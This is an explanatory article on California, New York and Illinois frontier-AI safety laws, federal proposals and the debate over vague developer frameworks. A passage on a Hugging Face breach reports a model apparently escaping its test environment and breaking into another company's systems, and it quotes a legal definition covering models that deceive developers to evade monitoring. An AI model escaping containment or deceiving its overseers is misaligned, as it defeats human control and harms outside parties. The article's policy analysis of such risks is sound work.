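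California and New York go further than the EU on internal deployment. Their definitions cover a company as soon as it starts training a frontier model. A large developer normally has to send the state, every three months, a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public can't see these summaries, but officials may learn from them about a dangerous model before its release.

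Smaller companies have lighter duties. A developer with a frontier model but only $400 million in revenue does not need a framework, though it must still report critical safety incidents. In New York, the main penalty clause covers only large developers, so the state would have trouble punishing a small one that kept an incident secret.

### Can a state stop a dangerous release?

Neither California's law nor New York's forbids releasing a model whose risk exceeds a stated level, and Illinois's does not appear to either. The California and New York laws require a developer to describe how it reviews its mitigations before deployment, but they don't require the review to reach any particular result. A company could publish a report that rates its model's risk as high and release the model anyway, as long as its framework allowed this.

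New York's one outright ban bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying their share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and contains nothing about risk. The state can therefore object to a model if its developer has not filed the statement, but it cannot object on the grounds that the model is dangerous.

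A company can also change its framework at any time. In both states, it has 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. It could loosen a threshold on 1 March, release a model under the new rule on 2 March and publish the change on 31 March. The EU's five-day rule is better, although the company sends the copy to officials and not to the public. Requiring the company to publish a change before relying on it would be simple.

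### What legislators dropped

Earlier proposals were stricter than SB 53. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics objected that it created new liability for harm caused by AI and required developers to build a way to shut down their models and cloud computing companies to verify their customers' identities. SB 53 left these measures out. A draft of SB 53 included annual independent audits, according to LegiPlex's summary, but the final law does not. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the law's weakening to industry lobbying.

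New York's legislature went further in 2025 and passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned deploying any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law, which the governor signed in March 2026, has no such ban. Legislators had already removed a requirement for outside auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. They added the disclosure statement and the fees, and gave the state's Department of Financial Services the power to write further rules.

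The ban would have been hard to apply, since "unreasonable risk" is no more precise than the companies' own "acceptable risk". But it would have let a court consider whether a release was too dangerous. Under the current law, a court would consider only whether the company had kept its promises, reported incidents and told the truth.

Dropping the audits may matter more in practice. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law protects whistleblowers, but staff cannot report a missing safeguard they don't know about. Anthropic overlooked a gap in its filters for eleven months, and an annual audit might have found it sooner.

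### A breach that California's law did not cover

The Hugging Face breach was an early test of SB 53, and the law did not cover it, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The definition of a critical safety incident explains why. An incident counts if it meets one of four conditions:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
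- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The breach apparently injured nobody and caused far less damage. It could have met the fourth condition only if the model had deceived OpenAI itself, and that condition excludes tests designed to bring out such deception.

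The definition therefore misses many of the incidents that regulators would most want to know about. If a model escapes its test environment and breaks into another company's systems, its containment has failed, even if it did little damage. New York has a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but it uses the same definition, so the deadline would not have applied. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, has called the outcome a mistake. A better definition would include any unauthorised access by a frontier model to an outside system.

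California does not appear to have penalised anyone under SB 53. The watchdog group's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex is the clearest public allegation that a company broke its framework, but the attorney general has not announced a case over it. The laws in New York and Illinois are not yet in force.

### Federal proposals

Congress could replace the state laws before anyone has tested them. *The Great American AI Act*, a bipartisan discussion draft, would override state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years after it took effect, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody had formally introduced it by early December 2026. The GW Regulatory Studies Center notes that the draft would also require an independent third party to assess developers, which California and New York do not require. Whether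 replacing the state laws with the draft's rules would improve safety depends on what the assessors could see and what would happen if a developer failed an assessment.

Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a different bill in September. Mills reports that it would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A 90-day breach could cost $22.5 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. A daily penalty also gives a company a reason to fix a problem quickly.

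The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that under a draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress, the government could block a model only after showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Requiring a court's approval protects companies from officials who might block a model for political reasons. But imminent risk is very hard to prove for a model that nobody has released, because the evidence is usually ambiguous test results. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

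The Trump administration may act against state AI laws without waiting for Congress. KPMG (2026) warns that some of these laws could be challenged under an executive order on AI, and that it is unclear whether provisions that let companies follow equivalent federal rules instead would protect those laws. Developers still have to comply with the state laws until a court or Congress intervenes. Companies may apply the strictest state's rules everywhere, since running a separate safety process for each state would be expensive.

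### Do these laws reward vague promises?

The main objection to the state laws is that they punish a company for breaking its own rules, so a company with vaguer rules is safer. Suppose two developers release equally dangerous models with filters that stop 93% of dangerous requests. In their frameworks, the first developer promised to stop 95%, and the second promised "appropriate safeguards". Only the first has clearly broken the law, and its lawyers will probably advise it to use similarly vague wording in future.

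The companies' behaviour offers some support for this. In February 2026, the month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with much narrower commitments. But Anthropic gave other reasons for the change, and many of the vague passages are older than the law. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not define an acceptable level of risk in April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53.

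The penalties are also probably too small to influence how a company writes its rules. In the earlier example, a company earned $200 million by launching a month early, and a $1 million fine would be 0.5% of that. A public finding that the company broke its word could hurt it more, but companies already faced that risk when their promises were voluntary. The objection will become more serious if legislators raise the penalties without requiring clearer frameworks.

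Defenders of flexible rules reply that fixed technical limits would soon be out of date. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules, and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point. A July 2025 Carnegie Endowment analysis recounts the criticism that SB 1047's computing threshold could end up covering routine models while missing smaller, more efficient ones with dangerous abilities. If training efficiency tripled every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. It would then be far below the American threshold, and a year later below the EU's too.

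*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, makes a broader case for flexibility. Legislating too early may entrench ineffective rules, while waiting may leave society exposed. The report presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, with companies designing their own safeguards and government bodies checking their claims. It acknowledges that California still needs better ways to evaluate models and fuller reports of serious incidents. The report discloses that two of its contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, but its argument for gathering evidence does not depend on trusting either company.

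This is a good argument against writing a test score into a statute, but a weaker one for letting companies avoid numbers. A law could require each developer to state in advance what result its main safeguards must achieve and what it will do if they fall short. The developer would choose the test and the figure, and could update both as the technology changed. Some companies would choose easy targets, but regulators and customers could compare a target of 80% with one of 95%, which they cannot do with two promises of "appropriate safeguards".

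New York is in the best position to try this because its regulator may adopt "additional reporting or publication requirements" without a new law. California's route is slower because legislators would have to make the changes. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year from January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions. Illinois's auditors would also benefit, since they could check a stated figure much more easily than a promise to act appropriately.

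Limits on harm also stay useful longer than limits on technology. Britain's regulators still use the limits on the risk of death that HSE published in 2001, although factory machines have changed much since then. An AI law could set a similar limit on the chance that a model contributes to a mass killing, but estimates of that chance are currently too uncertain for a court to decide whether a company had exceeded the limit.
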